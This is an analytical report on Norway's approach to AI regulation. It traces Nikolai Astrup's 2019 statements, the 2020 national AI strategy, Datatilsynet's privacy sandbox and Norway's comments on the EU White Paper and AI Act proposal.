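# Nikolai Astrup on AI regulation, risk and the European approach

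## Astrup's statements as digitalisation minister in 2019

Nikolai Astrup, a Conservative Party politician, was Norway's first Minister of Digitalisation, serving in Erna Solberg's government from 22 January 2019 to 24 January 2020. During that year he began work on the country's first national strategy for artificial intelligence. He also argued, in speeches and in the Storting (the Norwegian parliament), that Europe should develop AI on its own terms and that Norway should help.

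Astrup had long been interested in Europe. He holds a master's degree in European politics and governance from the London School of Economics, was his party's spokesperson on European affairs for several years, and in 2012 and 2013 was vice-president of the European Movement in Norway, which favours EU membership. Before becoming digitalisation minister, he spent a year as Minister of International Development. He was then Minister of Local Government and Modernisation until the Solberg government left office on 14 October 2021.

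As digitalisation minister, Astrup had no ministry of his own and worked from the Ministry of Local Government and Modernisation. In February 2019, Torstein Tvedt Solberg, a Labour member of the Storting, asked what power Astrup would have over colleagues whose budgets he did not control. Astrup's reply, in Stortinget's *Spørsmål til skriftlig besvarelse med svar* (2019), lists his duties as the coordination of national IT policy, electronic communications and digital policy for business, with a little over 1.2 billion kroner in that year's budget. The speaker profile in Norway Summit's *How is Norway positioned in terms of digitization & artificial intelligence* divides these duties among three ministries. For matters involving several ministries, Astrup pointed to the cabinet and to a digitalisation committee chaired by the prime minister. He told Tvedt Solberg that he had already started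 an AI strategy. However, other ministers were responsible for much of what a law on AI would affect, such as hospitals and policing.

### How an EU law reaches Norway

A good deal of it also belonged to Brussels. Norway is outside the EU but inside its single market, through the EEA Agreement, a treaty in force since 1994 that covers Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein as well as the EU states. The three countries take on the EU laws that govern the market. For a new law the path runs like this:

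1. The European Commission drafts a proposal. Norwegian experts can sit in the Commission's expert groups at this stage, and the government can send in comments.
2. The European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the member states meet, amend the proposal and adopt it. Norway has no seats in the Parliament and no vote in the Council.
3. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein work out whether the law is "EEA-relevant", meaning that it falls within the agreement.
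4. The EEA Joint Committee, with the EU on one side and the three countries speaking with one voice on the other, agrees to add the law to the treaty's annexes, sometimes with adaptations.
5. The Storting gives its consent if the decision requires new Norwegian legislation or is otherwise especially important.
6. Norway writes the law into its own legal order. An EU regulation has to go in as it stands, while a directive leaves Norway to choose the form and method.

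Norway can refuse a law at the fourth step, but this can suspend the part of the agreement that the law affects, and Norway has never carried a refusal through. In practice, almost all of its influence comes in the first step, before any vote.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, had recently become Norwegian law through the EEA Agreement when Astrup took office. It began to apply in the EU in May 2018. The EEA Joint Committee added it to the agreement that July, and the new Personal Data Act, which brought it into Norwegian law, took effect the same month. *Datatilsynets og Personvernnemndas årsrapporter for 2019* (2020), a report to the Storting from Astrup's ministry, Kommunal- og moderniseringsdepartementet, still reflected the change. Under the GDPR, anyone who handles personal data needs one of six legal grounds, such as the person's consent. They must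 collect the data for a stated purpose and take no more than that purpose needs. People have a right to see the data others hold about them and to correct it. Health data get stricter protection than most.

### The February announcement

Astrup made the AI strategy public on 5 February 2019, two weeks after becoming digitalisation minister, at the Lerchendal conference in Trondheim. *Nasjonal AI-strategi* (Dalsmo, 2020), a set of slides by an executive at the research organisation SINTEF, gives the date. Its timeline also lists Norway as taking part in a European AI initiative in December 2018, before Astrup took office.

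He gave his reasons three days later, in the Ministry of Local Government and Modernisation's *Norwegian government to introduce a national strategy for artificial intelligence* (2019). He said AI could help solve problems in society, improve public services and create wealth in business, but also brought challenges, "especially related to ethics and protection of personal data". For both reasons, the government wanted one coordinated strategy. He added that technology "must serve people" and that the solutions Norway uses must safeguard rights such as the protection of personal data and the rule of law.

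Astrup illustrated the benefits with a project at the Institute for Cancer Genetics and Informatics at Oslo University Hospital, which the Research Council of Norway was funding. Researchers there meant to use AI to diagnose cancer more precisely than pathologists could, so that more patients might get treatment that suited them. In the release, he names two areas of concern but gives no example of harm in either. It's also a little awkward that his best example of benefit depends on medical data, where the privacy concern is most serious.

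The release mentions regulation twice, both times in the ministry's words rather than Astrup's, and as a way to support the use of AI. The strategy would cover how to "regulate and facilitate" AI so that Norway could exploit commercial opportunities, and the release lists "suitable regulations" with broadband and 5G among the things successful use depends on. It proposes guidelines for ethics, and nothing in it suggests that Astrup or his officials were considering, in February 2019, a law that would forbid some uses of AI or set conditions for others.

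He struck the same balance in his answer to Tvedt Solberg the following week, saying he wanted Norway to benefit as much as possible from the digital revolution while dealing well with challenges to security, working life and privacy.

Astrup had asked business, the public sector, universities and voluntary organisations for input, and researchers responded quickly. In slides prepared for a visit by the minister that spring, *Innspel til regjeringas arbeid med nasjonal strategi for kunstig intelligens*, the AI researcher Morten Goodwin (2019) asked for easier access to data for research and innovation, including health data, provided that the data were anonymised and their use followed the GDPR. The University of Oslo sent a note, *Første innspill til strategien for kunstig intelligens* (Universitetet i Oslo, 2019), the day before Astrup was due at the opening of NORA, a Norwegian network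 for AI research.

Civil servants were also using EU terms. *Kunstig intelligens*, an April 2019 presentation from the transport ministry, took its definition of AI from the EU (Fon, 2019), two years before the Commission proposed the AI Act. Anders Martin Fon also warned that AI could be a bigger challenge than many other digital innovations, especially on ethics.

### London and the Storting in May

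Astrup went to London on 8 and 9 May to learn how companies and public bodies there used AI. *The Norwegian Minister of Digitalisation to London* (2019), issued by the Ministry of Local Government and Modernisation the day before he left, lists planned meetings with the British digital minister, Margot James, and with Siemens, the British government's digital service and BenevolentAI, a company that uses AI to look for new medicines. His own Twitter post shows that he opened the AI conference, The Next Frontier, on the second day. In it, Astrup (2019) wrote that AI "is not an end in itself" but a means to one, and that he looked forward to discussing ethical issues as well as opportunities. He had stated the same principle at greater length in February. The post shows that he judged AI by what people use it for, which hardly anyone would dispute, but gives very little indication of what rules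 he wanted.

Two weeks later, on 22 May, Astrup had to be more specific when Tvedt Solberg asked him during the Storting's question hour how he would stop Norwegian data from merely adding to the power of Facebook, Google and Amazon. His reply, recorded in full in the minutes (Stortinget, 2019), is the most revealing thing he said about data that year.

Astrup first distinguished between the data people give away every day through their phones and computers, mostly to technology companies, and the data public bodies hold. He wanted public bodies to share, reuse and refine their data much more, because this would lay the groundwork for AI in public administration and for services that feel seamless to the user. He said all of this was possible while taking good care of privacy and security, but he didn't explain how.

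Tvedt Solberg pressed Astrup on who owns data. He called data the new oil, admitting that this was perhaps a cliché, and said Norway had managed its oil for the common good. Astrup replied that the state owns the data in China, companies own it in the United States, and the inhabitants own it in Europe, a comparison he called a bit schematic. He said Norway should start from the European position. He called the GDPR "a starting point" and said further work on governing data would have to build on it, especially once Norway began using data to develop AI.

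This is legally imprecise, because the GDPR gives people rights over data about them but doesn't make them owners, and a hospital or tax office can often process someone's data without asking. It is clearer as a political position, and it is probably the closest Astrup came in 2019 to explaining why he preferred a European approach. He saw three models of who controls data, and he thought Europe's was the right one because individuals have control. He also treated the existing law as unfinished.

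On whether the public should get a share when a company builds a product on public data and sells it around the world, Astrup answered that the public would benefit through jobs, better services and tax revenue, without the state taking a stake. But he volunteered a limit. In Britain, he said, the health service had given patient data to a company that Google had already bought, and so in effect to Google. He did not name the company, but the description fits DeepMind, which received the records of about 1.6 million patients from a London hospital trust. The British data protection regulator ruled in 2017 that the trust had broken the law. Astrup considered it out of the question for Norway to hand sensitive personal data to anyone. Sharing would still be based on consent, he concluded, "but there is also quite a lot of data" that can be shared without it (translated).

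### The UN panel's report

Astrup also contributed to an international text on AI that year, as a member of the UN's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation. Secretary-General António Guterres had set up the panel in July 2018 under Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba. Astrup joined while he was still Minister of International Development, but according to the United Nations the panel's 20 members served in their personal capacities, so he did not represent Norway. The panel delivered its report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, in June 2019. UN News led its article, *UN makes ‘declaration of digital interdependence’, with release of tech report* (2019), with the message that the digital future must be safer and more inclusive.

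The panel dealt with AI mainly in its recommendations on human rights and human agency. It said designers should build autonomous systems whose decisions can be explained and for whose use humans remain accountable. It called for audits and certification schemes to check AI systems against engineering and ethical standards, which governments, companies and others should develop together. It also said people should not delegate life-and-death decisions to machines.

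Audits and certification go well beyond anything in Astrup's own statements from February and May. He presumably found both acceptable, but the text is a collective one by 20 people from very different places, and readers can't tell from it which parts he argued for and which he merely accepted.

### The November speech

On 7 November 2019 Astrup spoke at a SINTEF seminar on AI and green technology, held for the state visit of Borut Pahor, the president of Slovenia. The speech was short and ceremonial, but in it he made his argument about Europe most directly.

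In *AI for a better future*, Astrup (2019) said that development would never again be as slow as it was then, and that AI was the one emerging technology that might revolutionise public services, industry and cities. The coming strategy would cover the opportunities as well as ethics, privacy and security. He told his guests that Norway was well placed to benefit but was a small country in AI, like Slovenia. EU and EEA countries therefore had to work together so that "European values are central in shaping the use of AI". He said the ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, from an expert group appointed by the Commission, were a very good basis for that.

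Astrup didn't explain why being small should matter. His exchange with Tvedt Solberg suggests a plausible reason, which is that a country of five million people can do little alone about companies the size of Google, but a bloc of several hundred million can do more. He also didn't define European values, though his earlier statements suggest they would include the rule of law and individuals' control over their personal data.

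The comparison with Slovenia was polite, but it left out that Slovenia, with less than half of Norway's population, has a vote in the Council and elects members of the European Parliament. When Astrup said "we need to work together in the EU and EEA", he spoke for a country that would have to adopt the resulting rules without having voted on them. This could count against his position, since other countries would write the common rules. It could also support his position, because if Norway will get the EU's rules anyway, it has good reason to help shape them early. Praising the guidelines in front of a visiting head of state is a small way of doing so.

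In the speech, Astrup asked for cooperation based on non-binding guidelines. He did not call for a common European law on AI. The only legal change he wanted was to remove rules, so that data could pass freely between EEA countries. Europe, he said, should get rid of "unjustified localisation requirements". Localisation requirements are rules that data must stay in a particular country, for example on servers there. His reason was economic, since AI depends on data and Europe would miss the benefits of the data economy if data stopped at each border.

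### Free data and privacy

Astrup named privacy as a main challenge in February and asked for free data flows in November, but he had not changed his mind about borders. The GDPR protects people and, though this gets less attention, also forbids member states to restrict the movement of personal data within the EU on privacy grounds. The reasoning is that if every country gives the same protection, no country needs to keep data at home to keep them safe. The EEA Agreement extends that arrangement to Norway. For non-personal data, the EU had passed a separate regulation in 2018 that bans localisation requirements unless public security justifies them, and Astrup's wording in November is close to it. Common privacy rules therefore make free flow defensible, which gave him a second reason to want rules at the European level.

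Datatilsynet, the Norwegian Data Protection Authority, had identified four GDPR principles that AI strains: fairness, transparency, purpose limitation and data minimisation. The last two are directly relevant to Astrup's plans. Purpose limitation means that a public body that collects data for one task can't freely reuse them for an unrelated one, even internally, and Astrup asked in the Storting for data to be reused across the public sector. Data minimisation means taking no more data than the task needs, but AI developers often want a lot because they can't tell in advance which data will be useful.

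The cancer project would face both problems. The GDPR treats scientific research as compatible with the original purpose if the researchers put safeguards in place, but a company that wants to turn the same records into a product is in a weaker position. Goodwin suggested anonymous data, which fall outside the GDPR, but it is hard to be sure that nobody can identify patients from detailed health records.

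In his answer on 22 May, Astrup drew a partial line between the two wishes, with consent for sensitive data and freer sharing for the rest. But he never said what the rest included. His wording covers both weather measurements and maps, which raise no privacy questions, and tax, school or welfare records, which do. A public body may sometimes lawfully share those records without consent, on another of the GDPR's six grounds.

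## Ethics, privacy and regulation in the January 2020 AI strategy

The government published its AI strategy in January 2020, the month Astrup left his post as digitalisation minister. He signed the foreword, so it counts as his own statement. The other chapters came from the ministry and set out the policy of the whole Solberg government.

### The foreword

In the *Foreword*, Astrup conceded that AI "presents some difficult questions". He asked who is responsible for the consequences of a decision that AI makes; what happens when autonomous systems make decisions that people disagree with and that, at worst, cause harm; and how Norway can make sure the technology doesn't reinforce discrimination, intentionally or not. He offered transparency, explainability and cautious testing as guiding principles but didn't define them. In the field, transparency usually means that people can find out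 that a system is in use and what it does with their data, and explainability means that someone can give the reasons for a particular result.

This is more specific than his 2019 speeches, but the principles address some of the questions better than others. Cautious testing should catch some harmful behaviour before a system reaches the public. Transparency and explainability help a rejected applicant or a regulator discover discrimination. But none of the three establishes who is responsible. An agency could fully explain how its model reached a wrong decision while the agency, the supplier and the caseworker all denied responsibility. Establishing responsibility requires liability rules or a clear assignment of duties, and Astrup proposed neither in the foreword.

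He also made a commercial argument, writing that Norwegians trust each other and respect human rights and privacy, and that leading the way in trustworthy AI "may prove a key advantage in today's global competition". The United States and China had come far with consumer applications, while Norway's strengths were its advanced industry and public sector. He named shipping, fish farming and petroleum among the fields where Norway led the world.

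Astrup gave no evidence for this, such as a customer who had chosen a Norwegian system because it was trustworthy, but there is a decent case for it. A shipping company buying a navigation system has far more to lose from an unreliable product than someone choosing a photo app, so proof of reliability might win orders. His own argument for common European rules weakens the case, which supports little more than the "may" he wrote. If every firm in the single market has to meet the same standard, a Norwegian firm's only advantage over a German one is having started earlier, and buyers outside Europe may care more about price.

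### Seven principles from the EU

For a fuller set of principles the government turned to the ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, which the Commission's expert group had published in April 2019. The group counts AI as trustworthy if it is lawful, ethical and robust, and it proposed seven principles on that basis. The Norwegian Government's *Trustworthy AI*, the strategy's chapter on ethics, adopts all seven. For a developer they come to this:

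1. Human autonomy and control: involve people at every stage to check quality and give feedback, and respect the right not to be subject to automated processing when a decision significantly affects someone.
2. Safety and technical robustness: build a system that behaves as intended and gives accurate, reproducible results, and keep the risk of unexpected harm to a minimum.
3. Privacy: follow the GDPR and its principles.
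4. Transparency: make decisions traceable and explainable to the people they affect, and tell people when they are dealing with a machine.
5. Inclusion, diversity and equal treatment: look for bias in the training data, remove it during collection if possible, and keep checking the system's decisions afterwards.
6. Benefit to society and the environment: consider the wider effects, and avoid damage to institutions and democracy.
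7. Accountability: set up ways to answer for the system and its results, before and after it goes into use, and make sure that others can audit it.

The government accepted that a developer may not be able to satisfy all seven principles at once. In that case, the developer should weigh them methodically and document the reasons for the choice. If no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the project "should not proceed in its current form". This is about the strictest provision in the strategy, but the developer decides whether a trade-off is acceptable and faces no penalty for ignoring the provision unless a law such as the GDPR also applies.

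### The principles applied to sick leave

Most of these principles came up when NAV, the Norwegian Labour and Welfare Administration, built a machine-learning model to predict how long a person's sick leave would last. By the 26th week of leave, NAV must hold a meeting with the employee, the employer and whoever certified the leave, usually a doctor, unless the meeting is obviously unnecessary. It must decide in week 17 whether to hold one. NAV built the model because it suspected that it held too many of these meetings. The caseworker would see the prediction, with three factors pointing to a longer absence and three pointing to a shorter one, and would then decide. The model could affect benefits indirectly, because a person NAV summons must attend and, in the extreme case, can lose sick pay for staying away.

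In 2021, NAV took the model through Datatilsynet's regulatory sandbox, a guidance scheme for selected AI projects. The project's final report, NAV (2022), discusses human control under Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The article does not apply if a caseworker really weighs the model's prediction. But a busy caseworker who has come to trust the model may accept every prediction, which makes the decision automated in practice. NAV hoped to automate the process fully eventually. NAV (2022) concludes that a fully automated summons to a meeting could fall under Article 22, because the person must attend. A decision not to summon someone could fall outside it, provided that the person has a real chance to ask for a meeting.

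NAV developed tests for equal treatment that compare results by characteristics such as sex, age and diagnosis. It treated failing to hold a needed meeting as a worse error than holding an unnecessary one, because the law makes the meeting the default. Even a correct prediction could lead to the wrong advice. A pregnant woman, for example, may have a long absence and still obviously not need a meeting. To check for discrimination on a characteristic the model doesn't use, NAV would have to process more sensitive data, which puts fairness in conflict with privacy.

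The biggest problem was the legal basis for training the model. When NAV uses the model, it processes data about the person whose case it is handling, and existing law probably allows that. To train it, NAV needed the records of many people who were no longer on sick leave, including diagnoses and free text from their sick notes. NAV and Datatilsynet found it doubtful that the law covered this. Without a lawful way to build the model, NAV couldn't lawfully use it either, even though it had arrived with a nearly finished tool and careful work on fairness and explanation.

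### Existing law and new law

*A good basis for AI*, the chapter on regulation in the Norwegian government's January 2020 strategy, notes that purpose limitation leaves an agency little scope to use its data for AI unless a statute permits it. The government wanted to widen that scope, much as Astrup had told the Storting. It described a similar gap in health care, where hospitals had no clear legal basis for using one patient's data, without consent, to treat another. Researchers could get an exemption from confidentiality, but it lapsed once a tool moved from the research project into treatment. This was an obstacle for the kind of cancer project Astrup had praised. The Storting dealt with part of this problem in June 2021 by amending the acts on health personnel and patient records.

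The government was much more cautious about restrictions. It wanted laws to be technology-neutral, and called it "challenging – and often inexpedient" to regulate a technology at an early stage, because this can distort the market and hold back innovation. Its example was deep fakes, which are convincing but false images or recordings. The same technique can produce synthetic data, which lets developers test systems without using real people's records. This is a good reason not to ban the technique, but a weak argument against regulating how it is used, because a law can forbid fake videos of candidates and still allow synthetic tax records.

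The same strategy welcomes an EU law on AI. The government expected the Commission to propose one in 2020, building on the expert group's guidelines, and promised that Norway would take an active part. The two positions are consistent if the government objected mainly to Norway regulating first and alone. The government didn't say this explicitly, but it would also match Astrup's speeches.

The strategy gave closer attention to automated decisions by public bodies. The automated case systems then in use all followed rules written by programmers, so an agency could give the reasons that the Public Administration Act requires for decisions about individuals. Machine learning finds patterns in past cases, and the reasons can be harder to extract. The government saw great potential in both methods but said an algorithm's judgement must be at least as sound and trustworthy as the human discretion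 it replaces, though it proposed no test for this. It also described a law commission's 2019 proposals without committing to them. Most of the commission's members wanted regulations to authorise full automation in specific areas, with an exception for decisions of little consequence. The commission also wanted agencies to document the legal content of their systems and normally publish it.

### Promises and what became of them

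The strategy was not binding on developers. The binding rules came from laws already in force, chiefly the GDPR, the Public Administration Act and anti-discrimination law. The Norwegian Government's *Introduction and summary* sets no period for the strategy, so its promises had no common deadline. The promises ranged from specific commitments to hopes. Stortinget's *Status tiltak fra KI-strategi 2020 (per september 2024)* (2024), an attachment to a written answer, records the status of each.

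| What the government would do | Kind of promise | Status in September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Establish a privacy sandbox | Specific action | Done in 2020 |
| Set transparency and accountability requirements for new public-sector AI systems | Specific action | Under way, with changes to the Public Administration Act under consideration |
| Review rules that hamper desirable uses of AI | Specific action | Listed as done |
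| Establish a platform for analysing health data | Specific action | Stopped after an EU court ruling on data transfers |
| Encourage industry standards, labels or certification | Encouragement | Under way, through European standards |
| Expect supervisory authorities to have the competence and power to check AI systems | Expectation | Under way, through the AI Act |

By then Jonas Gahr Støre's Labour-led government was in office, and it generously counted 31 of the 51 measures as followed up. It included the aim that Norwegian AI should rest on ethical principles, partly because the 2020 strategy contains seven of them. The promised review of rules that hamper AI had become a working group's review of whether Norway needed more regulation than the AI Act, which is nearly the opposite question. The transparency requirement, which would have given some legal force to Astrup's foreword, was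 still unfinished after more than four years.

Critics were more concerned about Norway's capacity to build AI than about ethics, privacy or regulation. In early 2019, when work on the strategy had only just begun, Tore Tennøe, director of the Norwegian Board of Technology, called Norway "far behind other countries" in the board's *Wanted knowledge promotion for AI*, though he added that it could learn from those ahead. Morten Irgens, a senior adviser at the university OsloMet, and Christen Krogh, its rector, were harsher after Astrup had gone into opposition. In *Hva vil egentlig regjeringen vil bruke KI-milliarden på*, they discussed the Støre government's plan to spend a billion kroner on AI research. They said the January 2020 strategy had already failed, and feared that the new money would be spent within it and that the government would put too little weight on taking part in developing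 the technology.

### How the sandbox works

Datatilsynet had lobbied for a sandbox before the strategy appeared, partly after a visit to England, where its British counterpart ran one. The government hoped companies would learn what privacy law requires and bring products to market sooner, while the authorities learned about the technology. Datatilsynet launched its sandbox in autumn 2020.

*Evaluering av Datatilsynets sandkasse for kunstig intelligens* (Stenstadvold, Eriksen and Markussen, 2023) describes how projects are admitted to Datatilsynet's AI sandbox. A project must use or relate to AI, benefit individuals or society, stand to gain from taking part, and fall under Datatilsynet's supervision. A panel of staff from different fields talks to every applicant. An outside group, including the equality ombud and the state innovation agency, advises on public benefit, and Datatilsynet's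 management chooses the projects. The first round drew 25 applications, but the fourth, in early 2023, drew only six. According to its *Årsrapport for 2025*, Datatilsynet has since moved towards admitting projects continuously.

The guidance is free and usually lasts three to six months. Participants agree a plan with a team of lawyers, technologists and social scientists, and typically attend three to five workshops. The team can help with a data protection impact assessment, the GDPR's analysis of the risks to people, and suggest legal or technical solutions. According to launch slides published by Digdir, the Norwegian Digitalisation Agency, participants can also have an informal inspection to learn what a real one might require. Datatilsynet provides no test platform and doesn't certify anything. Each project ends with a public report.

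The law applies throughout, and Datatilsynet can't exempt anyone from it. Its advice is not a formal decision, so participants remain responsible for what they do. Datatilsynet has said that it doesn't intend to take corrective action against them while they take part, which reassures nervous companies but doesn't make unlawful processing lawful.

Stenstadvold and colleagues, consultants hired by Datatilsynet, based their evaluation on 25 interviews and a document review. Participants were very satisfied, and the consultants thought participants would have struggled to get the same benefits elsewhere. The consultants also found that Datatilsynet needed more technical expertise and took too long to approve the final reports.

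### Watchdog and partner

Paul and Åm (2025), in *From watchdogs to partners in tech innovation*, asked how the regulator, Datatilsynet, understood its job. They analysed its annual reports, the sandbox projects' plans and final reports up to February 2025, and seminar transcripts. They also interviewed three Datatilsynet officials between August and October 2024. They found that the officials saw themselves as partners in finding solutions, as interpreters who give vague GDPR rules a concrete meaning, and as learners.

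The Norwegian Police University College brought PrevBot, a system to detect adults grooming children in chatrooms, to the partnership. Datatilsynet told the college plainly that it had no legal basis for processing live chats to train the model. The university NTNU tested Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, with 15 users. If a student emailed to ask for exam adjustments on health grounds, Copilot would get access to the student's health data. NTNU decided against full deployment.

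The roles also conflicted. One official who had worked on the NAV case told Paul and Åm that when the law hindered innovation, the team would raise the issue, for instance by pressing the ministry to change the law. In a project on software that tracks pupils' performance, Datatilsynet advised the owners to use a pending amendment of the Education Act to get the legal basis they lacked. Paul and Åm find this troubling in a body whose main task is to enforce data protection. A new statute at least goes through public consultation and the Storting, which the NAV report cited as an advantage. The concern is stronger where Datatilsynet decides, largely out of public view, which projects have enough "public value" to get help.

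The officials complained that they had no way to follow up. NAV still lacked its legal basis when Paul and Åm wrote, nearly four years after the sandbox project ended. Paul and Åm interviewed only three people, all from the regulator, so their study is good evidence of how Datatilsynet sees its work but can't show whether the sandbox has made Norwegian AI more lawful. It does support one of the officials' worries, that the sandbox takes staff away from enforcement. Datatilsynet had 68 employees and more than 4,200 new cases in 2023. By 2025 it had 65 employees and 5,532 new cases, and complaints from individuals had doubled in a year.

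## Norway's input to the EU White Paper and the AI Act proposal, 2020 to 2021

Linda Hofstad Helleland, a Conservative like Astrup, took over the digital portfolio on 24 January 2020 as Minister of Regional Development and Digitalisation. The European Commission published its White Paper on AI, a consultation document on promoting and regulating the technology, on 19 February 2020 and proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Norway commented on both while Helleland was in charge of digital policy.

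These comments are easy to attribute to the wrong minister because Astrup and Helleland worked in the same ministry. Astrup, who had been digitalisation minister there, became its head as Minister of Local Government and Modernisation. He led it until the government left office in October 2021, but AI was Helleland's responsibility during that time. As a member of the cabinet, Astrup shared responsibility for the government's positions, but that doesn't show that he wrote or argued for any line in them.

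### The White Paper's test for high-risk AI

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had announced that Europe needed a coordinated approach to the human and ethical consequences of AI. According to the Danish Government's *Grund- og nærhedsnotat til Folketingets Europaudvalg*, a memo to the Danish parliament's European committee, the White Paper followed up that announcement and the Commission's 2018 AI strategy. The Commission wanted to invest in AI and also to write new rules for it, mainly for high-risk applications. It suggested a test with two parts:

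1. The sector is one where significant risks are likely, given what normally goes on there. The Commission's examples were health care, transport, energy and parts of the public sector.
2. The particular use is also likely to create significant risks, such as injury, death or serious consequences for someone's legal rights.

Under the European Commission's 2020 White Paper, an AI application would generally count as high-risk only if both its sector and its specific use were likely to involve significant risks. The Commission made exceptions for recruitment and for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, which it would treat as high-risk in any sector. Developers of high-risk AI would have to meet requirements on training data, record-keeping, information to users, accuracy and human oversight, and show that they had met them before putting the system on the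 market. Other developers would follow existing law and could apply for a voluntary quality label.

A tool that looks for cancer in tissue samples, like the one Astrup praised in 2019, meets both parts of the high-risk test, because health care is a risky sector and a missed tumour can kill the patient. A hospital's booking system is in the same sector, but it isn't high-risk because a fault in it will normally delay patients rather than harm them. The Commission used hospital appointments to explain why the sector alone should not determine whether a system is high-risk.

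The list of sectors is the weak point. A landlord's system for rejecting tenants can do real harm, but housing was not among the Commission's examples. If the final list also left it out, how the system was used would not matter.

### The joint comment of June 2020

Norway responded to the White Paper consultation jointly with Iceland and Liechtenstein on 3 June 2020. The consultation closed on 14 June, according to *KI-forordningen om europeisk regelverk for kunstig intelligens*, Europalov's page tracking the AI Act in the EU and Norway. Norway may also have sent its own paper. According to Bårdsen's (2020) summary of the joint comment, *EEA EFTA Comment on Artificial Intelligence and Data Strategy*, the three governments agreed with the Commission that existing law already covered many of the issues AI raises. They supported a risk-based approach to any new rules.

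Most of their requests concerned data, because they were also answering the Commission's data strategy. They supported a single European data space and asked the Commission to include them in all future work on the European data economy. They wanted Europe to uphold the free flow of data, and said they would welcome a review of intellectual property rules, especially the Database Directive. This 1996 law lets the maker of a database stop others from extracting its contents.

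Support for a risk-based approach commits a government to very little, because a risk-based law could regulate three uses of AI or three hundred. In the summary, the three governments don't say which uses they would regulate. The Danish Government gave a criterion in *Det danske høringssvar til Kommissionens meddelelse Om kunstig intelligens*, which asked the Commission to limit the high-risk category to applications that "can actually cause serious risks", so that the rules would not hold back harmless ones.

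The remark about existing law is more informative because it implies that new rules should fill gaps rather than start afresh. This fits the January 2020 strategy, in which the Norwegian government was wary of regulating a technology early. The request for inclusion reflects Norway's position outside the EU, since a member state wouldn't need to make it.

The three governments also wrote of "common European values", nearly the same phrase Astrup had used in his November 2019 speech. The similarity is weak evidence that he influenced the text, because the phrase was widely used in Brussels and three countries had to agree on the wording.

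Norway's support for free data flows was a little ahead of its own law. *Data as a resource*, a Norwegian Government report to the Storting, acknowledges that in March 2021 the country was still working to incorporate the EU's 2018 ban on data localisation requirements into national law.

The EEA Council, where ministers from both sides of the EEA Agreement meet, also discussed the White Paper. IAPP's *EEA Council highlights importance of data transfers, AI in joint statement* quotes the Council's members on the need for "harmonized enforcement" of laws such as the GDPR. They also called the White Paper important.

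### The risk tiers of the 2021 proposal

By April 2021 the Commission had dropped the two-part test. In a communication published with the proposal, the European Commission said it wanted to promote AI and address its risks "equally". Wikborg Rein's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), an article by a Norwegian law firm, divides the proposal into four tiers:

- **Unacceptable risk.** The Commission proposed to ban AI that manipulates people subliminally, or exploits their age or disability, in ways likely to cause physical or psychological harm. It would also ban social scoring by public authorities, and police use of live biometric identification in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding missing children or stopping an imminent terrorist attack.
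- **High risk.** Providers could sell these systems only if they met set requirements.
- **Limited risk.** People would have to be told that they were dealing with a machine, that a system was reading their emotions, or that a realistic image or recording was fake.
- **Minimal risk.** Most AI would face no new obligations.

An AI system could be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first applied if EU product law required an outside body to check a product before sale, and the AI was that product or a safety component of it. The second applied if the system was meant for a use on a list that included hiring, marking exams, running the water or electricity supply, deciding who gets public benefits, policing and border control. The Commission could add to the list later.

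In *EU's Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act*, a newsletter from the law firm Schjødt, Storesund and Eidissen stress that a system's purpose matters as well as its function. They list the requirements for high-risk systems: risk management, control of training data, technical documentation, logging, information to users, human oversight, and adequate accuracy and security. The maximum fine would be 30 million euros or 6 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

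The cancer tool would normally be high-risk under the product route, because EU law treats software for diagnosing disease as a medical device, and software for diagnosing cancer generally needs an outside check. The booking system is not a medical device and is not on the list, so it falls into the minimal tier. If it includes a chatbot for patients, the provider has to design the chatbot so that patients know they are dealing with a machine. If the system starts ranking patients by how urgently they need treatment, it may become a medical device and therefore high-risk.

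Both tools are therefore classified as they would have been under the White Paper, with one possible exception. EU law lets hospitals make devices for their own use without an outside check if they meet certain conditions. A cancer tool that Oslo University Hospital built and never sold might then have fallen outside the high-risk tier, although a missed tumour would be just as dangerous. Under the White Paper's test, it made no difference who had built the tool.

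The proposal also defined AI very broadly, covering machine learning, systems that follow logical rules, and ordinary statistical methods. This mattered in Norway, where the public sector's automated case systems followed rules written by programmers. Such a system could have become high-risk AI if it decided who qualified for a benefit, even though it hadn't been trained on data. NAV's sick-leave model was harder to classify because it used machine learning but helped a caseworker decide whether to hold a meeting rather than whether to pay.

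### Preparing the Norwegian position

The ministry invited comments on 26 May 2021, five weeks after the Commission presented the proposal. *Innspill til arbeidet med EUs forslag til KI-forordning* (2021), now published under the name of the present digital ministry, Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, lists 24 submissions. Public bodies were the largest group, including NAV, the Coastal Administration and the Anti-Discrimination Tribunal. Business responses came from the trade association IKT-Norge, the classification company DNV and Microsoft's Norwegian arm. The Norwegian Consumer Council (Forbrukerrådet) and three employee organisations, YS, Negotia and NITO, also replied. The list includes no hospital or police body, although the proposal would have affected both more than most.

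Datatilsynet (2021) replied on 10 June and welcomed the proposal. Its first concern was overlap with privacy law. The Commission had said in the introductory text that data protection law would still apply, and Datatilsynet wanted this stated in Article 1, where it would be binding.

Datatilsynet also wanted data protection authorities to supervise the new law in every country. It argued that they already enforced the GDPR against AI systems and that companies would deal with one regulator instead of two. The argument is fair for systems that use personal data but weaker for software that controls a power grid, and Datatilsynet stood to gain the job. It also asked for a more independent European AI Board, because the Commission had given itself the leading role on the board, and for clearer rules on how national authorities would cooperate on cross-border cases.

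Datatilsynet gave its most specific comments on regulatory sandboxes, having opened its own the previous autumn. It warned that a duty to supply IT infrastructure would make sandboxes harder to set up. It suggested making clear that taking part is no "stamp of approval", and preferred guidelines from the Board on running a sandbox to binding rules.

Datatilsynet had more serious doubts about Article 54, which would have let sandbox participants reuse personal data, originally collected for other purposes, to develop AI in certain public interests. These included public health but not welfare administration, so the article might have helped the developers of a cancer tool but not NAV, which was in Datatilsynet's sandbox that year with a model it had no clear legal basis to train. Datatilsynet found it unclear how the article related to existing privacy law and called for a thorough analysis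 of whether such wide access was compatible with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. It also objected that a sandbox has room for only a few participants, who would gain an advantage over their competitors and might join to get the data rather than to develop AI responsibly.

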